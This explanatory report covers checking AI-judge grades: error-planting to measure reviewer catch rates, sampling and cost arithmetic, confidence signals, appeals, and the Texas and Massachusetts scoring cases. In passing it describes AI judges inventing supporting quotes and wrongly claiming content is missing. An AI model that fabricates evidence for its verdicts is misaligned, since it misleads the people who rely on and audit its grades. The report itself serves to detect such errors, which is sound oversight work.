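A reviewer's signature should protect readers from reports that are plausible but wrong, yet people sometimes sign work they haven't read. The loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, is a well-documented example. It caught fire in midair over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the wider causes.

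One of the inquiry's main subjects was the Nimrod's safety case. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The manufacturer BAE Systems did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and the company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

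The inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what happened next:

- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hazard behind the accident, a fire risk from a hot-air duct close to fuel, was both. It had the number H73.
- At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.
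- QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
- The project team also signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable".

The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologized and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

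*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) criticises military safety cases for producing "paper safety", and several of its criticisms also apply to grading reports. Audits examined the process instead of the substance, much as an audit of a grading record might confirm that every field has an entry without checking whether the quotes support the verdicts. Safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, as a rubric does when it gives a kidney warning the same weight as advice to keep moving. They also set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for what might make it unsafe. Similarly, a reviewer who reads only the quotes chosen to support "met" verdicts may miss evidence against them.

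The comparison with the Nimrod safety case has limits. The inquiry traced the fire to design flaws introduced between about 1969 and 1989, not to the safety case. BAE Systems deliberately withheld information from its customer, whereas an AI judge that invents a quote may not be trying to mislead anyone. A single hazard destroyed the aircraft, but one wrong verdict usually changes a total score only slightly. Grading also produces thousands of similar decisions, so a team can estimate an error rate and easily rerun the judge, which nobody could do with the Nimrod's hazards. And the Nimrod is famous because it failed, so we can't use it to estimate how often orderly paperwork hides a danger.

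Haddon-Cave considered safety cases invaluable when used properly, but he wanted them to be shorter, written with the people who operate the aircraft, and renamed "Risk Cases" to focus attention on risk. A grading report could follow the same principle by listing unresolved and corrected verdicts before the total and the verdicts that passed.

### Planting errors to test the review

A signature or a "reviewed" stamp doesn't show how many errors the reviewer would have noticed. Even experts who knew the AI could be wrong flagged fewer than half of the planted errors in the EduPanel study. A second AI judge's approval is no substitute for this measurement either, because judges often share errors. A team can measure its own catch rate by planting errors as a routine part of reviewing:

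1. Choose 40 verdicts from a batch of, say, 1,000 that two people have already confirmed as correct. Turn them into errors of the kinds the judge usually makes, such as overlooked passages and irrelevant quotes.
2. Rewrite the quotes and explanations to fit the false verdicts, so that a mismatch doesn't give them away. Store the originals separately.
3. Tell reviewers that some batches contain planted errors, but not how many or where.
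4. After the review, count how many planted errors the reviewers flagged. Have a second person confirm the other flagged verdicts, since some will be false alarms.
5. Restore the 40 original verdicts and recompute the totals. The program should refuse to release any grade in the batch until it has done this.

Suppose the reviewers catch 18 of the 40 planted errors and also find 27 genuine ones. Then:

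catch rate = 18 ÷ 40 = 45%

estimated genuine errors = 27 ÷ 0.45 = 60

The reviewed set therefore probably contained about 60 genuine errors, of which about 33 remain. A report that read only "reviewed, 27 errors corrected" would give the impression that few or none remain.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only 40 planted errors. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 31% to 60%, which implies roughly 45 to 88 genuine errors. That range treats the 27 genuine errors found as fixed, and allowing for chance in that number widens it to roughly 40 to 95. Planting more errors, or combining the results of several batches, narrows the range. If reviewers had caught 72 of 160 planted errors, the catch rate would still be 45%, but the first range would shrink to about 51 to 72.

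All of these figures assume that planted errors are as hard to spot as genuine ones. If the planted errors are easier, the estimated number of genuine errors is too low. If reviewers caught 45% of the planted errors but only 30% of the genuine ones, the 27 genuine errors they found would be out of about 90, not the estimated 60. Crude planted errors may be too easy to spot, since EduPanel's experts caught the largest errors about twice as often as the smallest. Copying the pattern of mistakes found in earlier audits helps, but it can't reproduce the kinds of mistake that every earlier reviewer missed.

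Once the team has enough planted errors of each kind, it should calculate separate catch rates for false "met" and false "not met" verdicts. A combined rate of 45% could hide the fact that reviewers catch most irrelevant quotes but almost no overlooked passages. The team should also report the false-alarm rate alongside the catch rates, because reviewers who know about the planted errors may start flagging anything that looks unusual.

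A variant tests whether reviewers read the evidence. The program replaces the quotes for verdicts correctly marked "met" with other sentences from the same work. These sentences pass the quote match because they are genuine, just as the random web addresses in Ding and colleagues' experiment were real addresses. If reviewers approve most of the altered entries without comment, the quotes are making the report look verified but not helping anyone verify it.

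If managers reward reviewers for catching more planted errors, reviewers have a reason to learn what those errors look like, and the catch rate can then rise while they still miss genuine errors. It is more useful for managers to treat a low rate as a reason to change the review screen, cut the workload or have the batch reviewed again.

### Showing who checked what

The word "reviewed" can cover anything from a program matching quotes to a person searching the whole work. A report should say which of these happened for each verdict. For the lisinopril answer, it could include this table:

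| Final verdicts | Program | Reviewer A | Not yet done |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, C3, C4 and C6: met | Found the quote in the answer | Confirmed that the quote supports the criterion | Search for passages that contradict the verdict |
| C2: not met (corrected) | Could not find the quote | Searched the whole answer | None |
| C5: not met (corrected) | Found the quote after the judge trimmed it | Rejected the quote and searched the whole answer | None |
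| C7: met (corrected) | Had no quote to match | Found the passage on emergency symptoms | None |
| C8: not met | Had no quote to match | Searched the whole answer | None |

The software should generate these entries from logged actions rather than let reviewers tick a box. The report must not credit a reviewer with searching an answer they never opened. A log can show that someone opened the work but not that they read it carefully, so the report should also show, next to the labels, the share of planted errors that reviewers caught. Without that figure, the labels could become another unchecked feature that raises trust.

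According to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the Military Aviation Authority found that safety cases too often stored evidence without linking it to the claim that the aircraft was safe. A grading report could likewise collect many logs, hashes and quotes and still leave readers unable to tell why a verdict stands. For each corrected or disputed verdict, one sentence from the reviewer on what decided it helps readers more than another page of records.

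The report also needs a statement of what nobody graded, since faults that no criterion covers don't affect the total. For the lisinopril answer, it might read:

> This grade covers eight criteria, none of which addresses what the patient should do if the pain lasts longer than a few weeks. No one has checked the answer for harmful advice outside these criteria. The judge had the full answer but no medical reference source.

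The statement should sit next to the total, where someone who reads only the number will see it. It also has to be specific to the rubric and the work, because readers would soon learn to skip a standard warning that AI can make mistakes. The statement can draw on faults that people note before they see the rubric, but if the same fault keeps turning up, it is better to add a criterion for it.

### Whether a single score would be safer

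Publishing only a holistic score may not prevent false assurance. It would remove the quotes and verdicts, and any unearned trust they attract, but people can trust a bare number too much as well, and it gives them less to test. If GPT-4o had given the first Polish judgment 88 out of 100 with no breakdown, the score would have been just as wrong. Readers could have found the error by comparing it with the committee's total of 37, but they couldn't have told where GPT-4o went wrong.

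The breakdown makes the source of the gap easy to find. The criteria for legal provisions and factual analysis account for 50 of the 51 points between the two totals. Even without the committee's grades, a reviewer who looked up the cited articles could have started to question the score of 28 out of 30.

This advantage depends on someone looking up the quotes. No one has yet run an experiment comparing itemized reports with a single number on the same wrong grades. Such an experiment could also test an itemized report with irrelevant quotes. If people accepted the wrong grades equally often with both itemized reports, and more often than with the number alone, the itemized format would be doing harm. Until someone runs that experiment, a team that hasn't reviewed its itemized reports should mark every verdict "AI judge only, not reviewed" and leave the signature space empty.

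## Deciding how many verdicts to check and what it costs

If an AI judge grades 500 outputs on 12 criteria each, it produces 6,000 verdicts. Peng and colleagues' annotators needed 12 minutes per question for long work, and at that rate checking every verdict would take 1,200 hours. The team therefore has to check a sample, chosen to suit the purpose of the audit. With a random sample, the team can estimate how many verdicts in the batch are wrong. A targeted sample, drawn from suspicious verdicts, turns up more errors to correct but reveals little about the verdicts nobody suspected.

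### What a clean random sample proves

Suppose reviewers check 300 of the 6,000 verdicts at random and find no errors. If 1% of all verdicts were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to 60 wrong verdicts. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of error-free checks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to safety tests and calculates that ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean results.

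The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 44%, as in the EduPanel study, the limit rises to 1% ÷ 0.44, or about 2.3%, which allows about 136 wrong verdicts. Reviewers would have to check 680 verdicts without finding an error to bring the limit back to 1%.

False alarms raise the estimate, so a second person should confirm each flag before the team counts it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that such mistakes matter most when what is being counted is rare.

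If a judge gets 6% of verdicts wrong, a sample of 300 would almost never be free of errors. Reviewers who caught every error would find about 18, and the 95% interval for the error rate (by Wilson's method) would run from 3.8% to 9.3%, or about 230 to 560 wrong verdicts in the batch. The familiar formula based on the normal distribution is a poor choice here because it gives an interval of zero width when a sample contains no errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also advises against it for samples smaller than a few hundred.

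### Checking every verdict on fewer outputs

Three hundred verdicts drawn at random would come from about 230 different outputs. Checking all 12 verdicts on 25 outputs also makes 300 and saves a great deal of reading. However, errors tend to cluster within outputs, so the 12 verdicts partly repeat the same information. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this overlap. It is 0 if errors on the same output are unrelated and 1 if the judge gets each output either entirely right or entirely wrong. With *m* verdicts per output:

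effective number of verdicts = number checked ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, the 300 verdicts carry as much information as 300 ÷ 2.1, or about 143, independent ones. Finding no errors would rule out error rates above 3 ÷ 143, or 2.1%, instead of 1%. Kaur warns that using an effective number in such a formula is only a first approximation, and recommends modeling the clustering directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives an upper limit of about 1.5% here.

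The 0.1 is an assumption, and the true correlation could be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, found an average correlation of 0.90 among questions built from the same rule. At that value, 300 verdicts on 25 outputs would give only as much information as about 28 independent verdicts. Verdicts on twelve different criteria should be less correlated than answers to variants of one question, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for clusters could triple the standard error.

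*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites evidence from clinical trials that pilots are usually too small to estimate the correlation ρ well. It also notes that standard corrections understate uncertainty when there are few clusters. Reporting the result for several values of ρ is safer than relying on a small pilot's estimate.

### Targeting errors without distorting the estimate

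Suppose 360 of the 6,000 verdicts are wrong, and a warning signal flags 1,200 verdicts, including 270 of the wrong ones. The other 90 errors are among the 4,800 unflagged verdicts. Reviewers check 200 randomly chosen flagged verdicts and 100 randomly chosen unflagged ones, and find 45 errors among the flagged verdicts and 2 among the unflagged.

Dividing 47 by 300 gives an error rate of 15.7%, far above the true 6%, because the sample contains too many suspicious verdicts. The team has to scale up each group separately:

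estimated errors = 1,200 × 45/200 + 4,800 × 2/100 = 270 + 96 = 366

That is an estimated error rate of 6.1% for the batch. The estimate is about as precise as one from 300 verdicts drawn at random, and reviewers find 47 errors instead of about 18. They would have found even more by checking only flagged verdicts, but then no reweighting could have let them estimate the error rate among the 4,800 unflagged verdicts.

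Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of design in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* by simulating audits of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, sampled at random within each group and reweighted the results. The method works even if the stated confidence is badly off, because it only determines the groups. With 200 checks, the typical error in estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy was 2.46 percentage points when larger groups got proportionally more checks. It was 4.56 points when every group got the same number, because too many of the checks went to the few low-confidence answers.

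They also asked whether a second AI model could do most of the checking, with people labeling only enough answers to measure and correct for its errors. Even under favorable assumptions, this required fewer human labels than direct checking in only 6 of 56 model pairings on one benchmark and in none on the other. Many of the checking models agreed with the answer key most of the time but accepted too many wrong answers.

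Reweighted audits can change results substantially. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), a reviewer who could not see the AI's labels checked 1,000 of 19,405 research papers that an AI pipeline had classified. Based on the audit, the researchers multiplied one of the AI's main counts by 0.415.

### What one check costs

Few studies have timed a task similar to checking a criterion-level verdict. In *HoT* (2025), people took about 47 seconds to verify an AI's answer to an arithmetic or reading question when the supporting facts were highlighted, 15 seconds less than without highlights. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants took 1.01 minutes to check a claim with an AI explanation and 2.53 minutes with ten retrieved paragraphs, but wrong explanations misled them.

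The way evidence is presented also affects how long a check takes. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) found that people took up to three times as long to verify cited information when the AI had reworded it instead of quoting it. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people read an average of 2.48 sentences when the AI ranked the evidence and showed it one piece at a time, compared with 3.85 when it selected a set.

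Savings are less dependable when the reviewer has to go back to a whole document, as studies of data extraction from medical papers show. In *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, one person needed a median of 16.4 minutes to extract the data from a trial, and a second person needed 8.0 minutes to verify them. Reviewing and amending a program's output took 13.8 minutes, which saved little. Newer AI systems gave mixed results. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that reviewing the AI's output took less than 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes faster than extraction by hand. A randomized trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, found a smaller difference that could be due to chance, with 27.5 minutes using the system and 34.5 without it.

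For the batch of 500, the following figures assume reports that take 10 minutes to read.

| Check | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict with a quote | 45 seconds | Close to the time measured in *HoT* |
| One claim of absence | 10.5 minutes | Assumed: 10 minutes to read, 30 seconds to decide |
| Regrading the output on all 12 criteria | 16 minutes | Assumed: 10 minutes to read, 30 seconds per criterion |

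The second row is the cost of confirming that something is missing, so auditors should first look for it with a word search or a second model. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists 37 criticisms in which an AI reviewer said information was missing from a scientific paper when it was there, sometimes in another section.

A model that does this search needs a specific question. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from clinical notes and tested whether AI judges scored the damaged note below the intact one. The judges did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, compared with 79% to 94% when the researchers had added or altered content. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each one, and a rubric already supplies such a list.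 But the better of the two methods built this way flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, so a model's search can't replace a person's reading where an omission would be dangerous.

### When itemized checking stops being cheaper

A fair comparison gives both methods the same statistical value, here that of 300 independent verdicts. If ρ is 0.1, regrading whole outputs requires 53 of them, which takes 14.1 hours. The cost of checking 300 separate verdicts depends on how many are claims of absence:

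| Share of verdicts that require reading the whole output | Time to check 300 separate verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8 hours |
| 10% | 8.5 hours |
| 20% | 13.0 hours |
| 30% | 17.2 hours |
| 100% | 40.8 hours |

Checking verdicts separately takes much less time than regrading whole outputs when nearly every verdict rests on a short passage. When more than about 23% of verdicts need a full reading, regrading is quicker. This break-even point depends on the correlation ρ. If ρ were 0.3, regrading would require 108 outputs and 28.8 hours, and separate checks would stay quicker until about 60% of verdicts needed a full reading.

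Itemizing helps less when the team needs to check one particular output completely. Checking twelve quoted verdicts takes 9 minutes, compared with 16 for regrading. But if even one of the 12 verdicts is that something is missing, the reviewer has to read the whole report anyway, and the total rises to almost 19 minutes. For work that takes less than three minutes to read, regrading is quicker even when every verdict has a quote. Itemizing therefore saves time mainly by letting reviewers skip verdicts.

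Itemized grades also take longer to produce. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess AI-written legal work. Scoring one document with a rubric took a median of 4.73 minutes, while choosing the better of two documents took 1.92 minutes. The comparisons also matched the intended order of quality more often, in 66.9% of cases against 54.2%. That result is partly suspect because the better documents tended to be longer, and the researchers estimate that length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for them. They also note that a rubric, unlike a bare preference, allows an audit of each criterion.

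Writing the rubric adds to the cost. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric, which cost about $29.50. One rubric shared by all 500 outputs adds almost nothing to the budget, but 500 separate rubrics would take about 148 hours to write, more than the 133 hours needed to regrade the whole batch. AI-written rubrics cost about $0.02 each in that study, though someone still has to check that their criteria are the right ones.

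### Choosing which verdicts to check

A verdict deserves attention if it is likely to be wrong, if an error would have serious consequences, or if checking it is quick. A simple score combines the three:

priority = chance of error × effect of an error ÷ time to check

The judge's confidence is one guide to the chance of error. In the DeepMind study, the least confident 15% of the AI's answers contained nearly half of its errors. Researchers usually measure this kind of signal by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a system that accepts a cheap judge's confident verdicts and sends the rest to a stronger model, and reports values of 0.76 to 0.84. But on prose with no reference answer, every judge it tested was confident and barely better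 than chance.

A team can set the confidence threshold with human-labeled examples. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a method that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit, with a stated level of confidence. The guarantee holds only if the labeled examples resemble the new work.

Disagreement between judges is another useful sign that a verdict may be wrong, but agreement is only weak evidence that it is right, because judges share errors. On one collection of conversations in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Jev's 12 most confident errors all had a confidence of at least 0.97, and three other judges made the same 12 errors, so neither low confidence nor disagreement would have flagged them. Asking the same judge again adds even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found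 that ten ratings from one model carried only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

A failed evidence check is more concrete. A verdict whose quote the program can't find, such as C2, needs review whatever the judge's confidence.

An error matters more when the criterion carries more weight or the output's score is close to the pass mark. Suppose an output needs to meet 9 of 12 criteria to pass. If it has exactly 9, a single false "met" may have let it through, so reviewers should check the "met" verdicts, which usually come with quotes and take little time to check. If it has 8, a single false "not met" may have failed it, and checking those verdicts usually means reading the whole work. A team that spends equal time on each kind of verdict will therefore check far fewer "not met" verdicts.

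### VERDI

Confidence signals often require extra calls or access to the model's internal probabilities, which many providers do not offer. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, instead estimate confidence from the reasoning that the judge writes in its single grading call. The authors work at Indeed, a job-search company, and one of their tasks is checking AI-written statements about job applicants:

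1. The judge lists each claim, looks for evidence in the source and marks the claim as verified, fabricated or not found. It then gives an overall verdict.
2. A program calculates the share of reasoning steps that agree with the verdict, how one-sided the results for the claims are, and how much of the quoted evidence occurs in the source.
3. A small statistical model combines these three signals with simple features such as the length of the reasoning and the number of hedging words. It learns from verdicts that people have labeled right or wrong.

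On three public datasets, VERDI's AUROC was 0.72 to 0.91 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 0.66 to 0.80 with GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's own probabilities scored only 0.37 to 0.52, because nearly all of them were above 0.999. In the company's internal tests on three criteria about factual accuracy and relevance, VERDI flagged 17.6% to 22.9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, and these contained 71% to 88% of the errors. The researchers appear to have chosen the cutoffs on the same data, so performance on new work will probably be somewhat lower.

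VERDI's AUROC was 0.46 on a criterion about exaggerated promises, slightly worse than guessing, while asking the judge for its confidence gave 0.74. Qi and colleagues explain that criteria on style and tone produce less structured reasoning, which leaves the program little to analyze. VERDI's score of 0.98 for grammar is weak evidence against this, because the judge was 99.4% accurate on that criterion and made only about three errors.

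The method also misses errors when the judge's reasoning consistently supports the wrong verdict. In 59% of the judge's errors on one of the public datasets, at least 80% of the reasoning steps agreed with the verdict. In the lisinopril example, VERDI would probably flag C2 for its invented quote but could easily miss C5, where the trimmed quote is real and the explanation agrees with the verdict. It might also raise false alarms when one bad claim among many rightly decides the outcome, since most of the steps then support the opposite verdict.

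A model trained on one kind of work may not work well on another. The version trained on Indeed's data, for example, scored 0.52 on news summaries. A team would need labels from its own batch, which it can get from the random part of its audit.

### A plan for the 6,000 verdicts

The plan below uses the times given earlier and assumes that 6% of verdicts are wrong and 30% are claims of absence. It also assumes a signal that flags 20% of verdicts and catches 75% of errors, which is about as good as VERDI on factual criteria. Finally, it assumes that flagged quotes and flagged claims of absence are equally likely to be wrong.

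| Part of the plan | Verdicts checked | Review time | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 verdicts on 53 outputs drawn at random | 636 | 14.1 hours | 38 |
| Flagged verdicts with a quote, from other outputs | 600 | 7.5 hours | 135 |
| Flagged claims of absence that could change a pass or fail | 40 | 7.0 hours | 9 |
| Total | 1,276 | 28.6 hours | 182 |

Only the first row is used to estimate the error rate. The whole plan takes about a fifth of the time needed to regrade the batch, and the checked verdicts include 182 of the 360 errors, about half. But reviewers who catch 44% of the errors they check would find only about 80 of those, leaving about 280 in the batch. Doubling the catch rate would correct as many errors as checking twice as many verdicts that are equally likely to be wrong, so some of the budget may be better spent on improving the review.

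The last two parts take about the same time, but the quoted verdicts contain 15 times as many errors. A team that only maximized corrections per hour would skip the claims of absence. It would then correct verdicts that gave too much credit and leave most of those that wrongly denied credit.

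## Handling appeals against an AI grade

People who dispute a grade look for the errors that auditors on a tight budget tend to skip. A student who got no credit for a point they made knows where the passage is, so appeals can uncover false "not met" verdicts with little searching, though they rarely reveal false "met" ones.

### An appeal in six steps

*Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) describes a programming course at Gebze Technical University in Turkey where language models graded the exams. One exam question can show how an appeal might work. It asked students what was wrong with a line of C++ declaring a copy constructor, which is code that copies an object. The line passes the object by value, which requires a copy, so the constructor would keep calling itself. The rubric gave up to 3 points for identifying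 the problem, 3 for explaining the endless recursion and 2 for discussing the correct syntax.

Suppose a student writes that "each copy needs another copy first, and that never stops", and the judge gives no points for recursion because the answer doesn't use the word. If the student sees only a score of 5 out of 8, they have to guess why they lost the other 3 points. The table shows how an itemized record helps at each step of an appeal.

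| Step | What an itemized record adds to a bare score | What it cannot help with |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tell the student that AI graded the work, whether a person checked it, and how to appeal | The notice can show which verdicts a person checked | Students who don't read the notice or can't afford a fee |
| 2. Give the student the work, the rubric and the grading record | The student sees which criterion cost points and what the judge cited | Influences on the judge that its explanation leaves out |
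| 3. Ask for the grounds of appeal, criterion by criterion, with a quote from the work | The student can contest one verdict and leave the rest alone | An objection to the criterion itself |
| 4. Have a person decide the contested criterion without seeing the first verdict | The person decides one criterion instead of regrading everything | Disagreement between careful human graders |
| 5. Send a written outcome and correct every result that used the old grade | The outcome can name the deciding passage, and a formula gives the new total | Copies of the old grade in other systems |
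| 6. Search other people's grades for the same fault | A program can list everyone who lost points on that criterion | A judge that is slightly too harsh on every criterion |

The fourth step is hard to keep blind because nobody appeals a "met" verdict, so a reviewer who receives only contested criteria can guess that the judge denied credit on all of them. Mixing in some uncontested criteria prevents this. The reviewer should also decide before reading the student's argument, then read it and record any change to the decision.

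A blind human decision can still depend on who makes it. In the Turkish course, two people independently scored the same 30 answers to a coding question worth 15% of the final exam. In the first session, one gave an average of 6.80 points and the other 9.00. A second reviewer should therefore settle close cases, at least where the result affects whether someone passes.

The fifth step can go wrong even after a successful appeal. Schools in Arlington, Texas, asked the state to rescore 4,370 tests, but Audacy's *Arlington ISD plans appeal of STAAR test results* reports that the published school ratings left them out. After the district appealed the ratings, six schools' letter grades rose and 38 other schools gained points, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*.

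### When the dispute is about the criterion

The C++ question asked only what was wrong with the line and why, but the rubric gave 2 of its 8 points for discussing the correct syntax. A student who lost those points could fairly object that the question hadn't asked for it. An itemized record makes this objection possible, since a score of 6 out of 8 would not show that syntax counted at all. But the record can't settle the objection, because the "not met" verdict is correct under the rubric.

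The reviewer should pass such an appeal to whoever is responsible for the rubric, and the decision should apply to everyone who answered the question. Dropping the criterion would raise a student with 6 of the 8 points, and none for syntax, to 6 out of 6. But a student with 5 points, including both for syntax, would fall from 63% to 50%. Giving everyone the 2 points avoids lowering anyone's grade, though it no longer rewards students who knew the syntax. In this course, a language model had generated the rubric, so the teachers could have had to defend a criterion they hadn't chosen.

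### Rescoring in Texas

Texas shows what happens when people appeal machine-given scores that come without itemized reasons. The state's STAAR tests use an automated scoring engine for most written answers in English. The Texas Tribune reported in 2024 that the engine is trained on 3,000 responses that people have scored twice, to predict the score a person would give. It therefore differs from a language model that follows a rubric and explains its verdicts.

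According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), an automated engine scores every English response first. At least a quarter of the responses then go to human scorers, whose scores replace the engine's. Responses that the engine flags as unusual or scores with low confidence also go to human scorers. An essay can earn up to 3 points for developing and organizing ideas and 2 for language conventions, but the agency calls the scoring holistic because scorers assess each response as a whole.

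According to the Texas Education Agency's 2023 account, each student's report gives the total points, a scale score and a performance level, and another report gives the average points earned on each question. For spring tests that the state releases to the public, districts also get images of the essays, according to the agency's *Reporting Events*. From spring 2026, users of the agency's reporting system could also download written responses for a class list, a campus or a whole district (Texas Education Agency, 2025). Someone could therefore compare an essay with the public rubric, but none of these reports gives a reason for its score, so a person appealing could say little more than that the score looked too low.

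District staff file the request, and a person rescores the response. The district pays $50 if the score doesn't improve and nothing if it does. The next table gives figures from The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

| Who asked for rescoring | Number sent | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | More than 4,600 answers | About 43% |
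| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| Dallas, third grade only, 2025 | About 450 tests | 85% |
| Alpine, a small district in West Texas, 2025 | 79 tests | About 37% |
| All of Texas, 2025, with some requests still under review | About 21,600 tests | 28% |

At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 scores rose, and seven students went from failing their English test to passing it. Some of them could then skip remedial English.

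Dallas would owe about $176,000 for 2025 at $50 for each score that did not rise, or $93 for each score that rose. For third grade alone, the cost would be about $9 per higher score. The fee discourages weak appeals but also deters people who can't risk the money. The school's principal doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would pay $50 for a second opinion, and was grateful that the district took the risk for them.

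### Why 35% is not the engine's error rate

Dallas chose which tests to send. An agency official told another district that schools typically appeal only tests with a reasonable chance of a higher score, so the 35% is weak evidence about the tests that nobody sent. Texas students took more than 3 million reading tests that year, and the nearly 6,200 scores that had changed by late July were about 0.2% of that total. This isn't the error rate either, because most of the other tests were not rechecked.

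Human scorers also disagree. Suppose a second scorer would give 20% of essays a higher score than the first did and 20% a lower one, though neither made a mistake. Texas doesn't lower a score on appeal, so the lower scores would count as "no change". The state would report that 20% of scores rose and none fell. That would make the first scorer seem harsh, even though the two are equally strict on average.

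People may have given some of the rescored tests their first score, since the agency official said that districts had asked for rescores of both human-scored and machine-scored responses. Comparing the share of scores that rose in each group would be a fairer test of the engine, provided the districts had chosen both groups in the same way. An even better test would be to have people rescore a random sample without seeing the first scores, and to count both increases and decreases.

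In July 2025, a Texas court ruled against districts that had challenged the scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. That is a good argument about small changes, but it is less convincing for Dallas's third graders, because nearly 40% of their rescored tests rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Ordinary disagreement between scorers would rarely produce gaps that large, although the district had chosen which tests to rescore.

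Criterion-level verdicts with quotes would have helped with Brister's objection. If the engine had denied credit for supporting evidence and a person had found some, anyone could have read the passage and decided who was right. But for a quality such as organization, two people could read the same passage and still disagree.

### What changed in Texas in 2026

The Texas Education Agency (2026) announced that, starting with the December 2025 tests, it would rescore reading and writing essays without waiting for a request when the student was within one point of the next performance level. For that first round, districts received a report comparing the original and updated scores. The state legislature had required hand rescoring of certain tests, but only from the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

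With the change, the students most likely to benefit from a single extra point no longer have to pay the fee or ask for a review. It doesn't help a student whose essay wrongly received 0 if that student is further from the next level. It also doesn't check the scores of students just above a boundary, which might be a point too high.

The state doesn't appear to have published a 2026 count of rescores requested by districts. The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that about 27,200 students had received extra credit after a manual review, or about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams, but that review was part of the agency's annual check of test results, not a response to district requests. The regraded responses were "text entry" answers, in which students type a number, a word or a short phrase. An agency spokesperson said that the automated scoring engine had graded none of them, so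 the figures are not evidence about the engine's accuracy.

The review is still a good model for the sixth step of an appeal. The spokesperson gave the example of a student who types "ferst" where the correct answer is "first". Once experts decide this spelling deserves credit, the state can find every student who typed it, including those who never complained. An itemized record of AI grading would allow a similar search for every answer that lost points on the same criterion for a similar reason.

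Some problems are visible only across many students' scores, so a family can't discover them from its own child's score. *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, from the Texas teachers' association ATPE, reports that no third grader received full credit for the essay in 2026. The question may have been hard, or the scoring may have been too strict.

### How a teacher found the Massachusetts error

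In Massachusetts, a teacher's complaint exposed a statewide scoring fault. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a technical problem caused an AI system to misscore about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the state's annual tests. Each year, the state education department gives districts preliminary results and time to report problems. During that period, in mid-July, the teacher, who worked at an elementary school in Lowell, noticed that a student's scores did not match the essays.

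Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three essays. Two scores appeared to be off by one and two points, which could have been ordinary disagreement. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. After the district reported the problem, the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department says it also rechecked the score distributions of randomly selected batches.

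The department said that the problem affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district. Its account doesn't explain the discrepancy.

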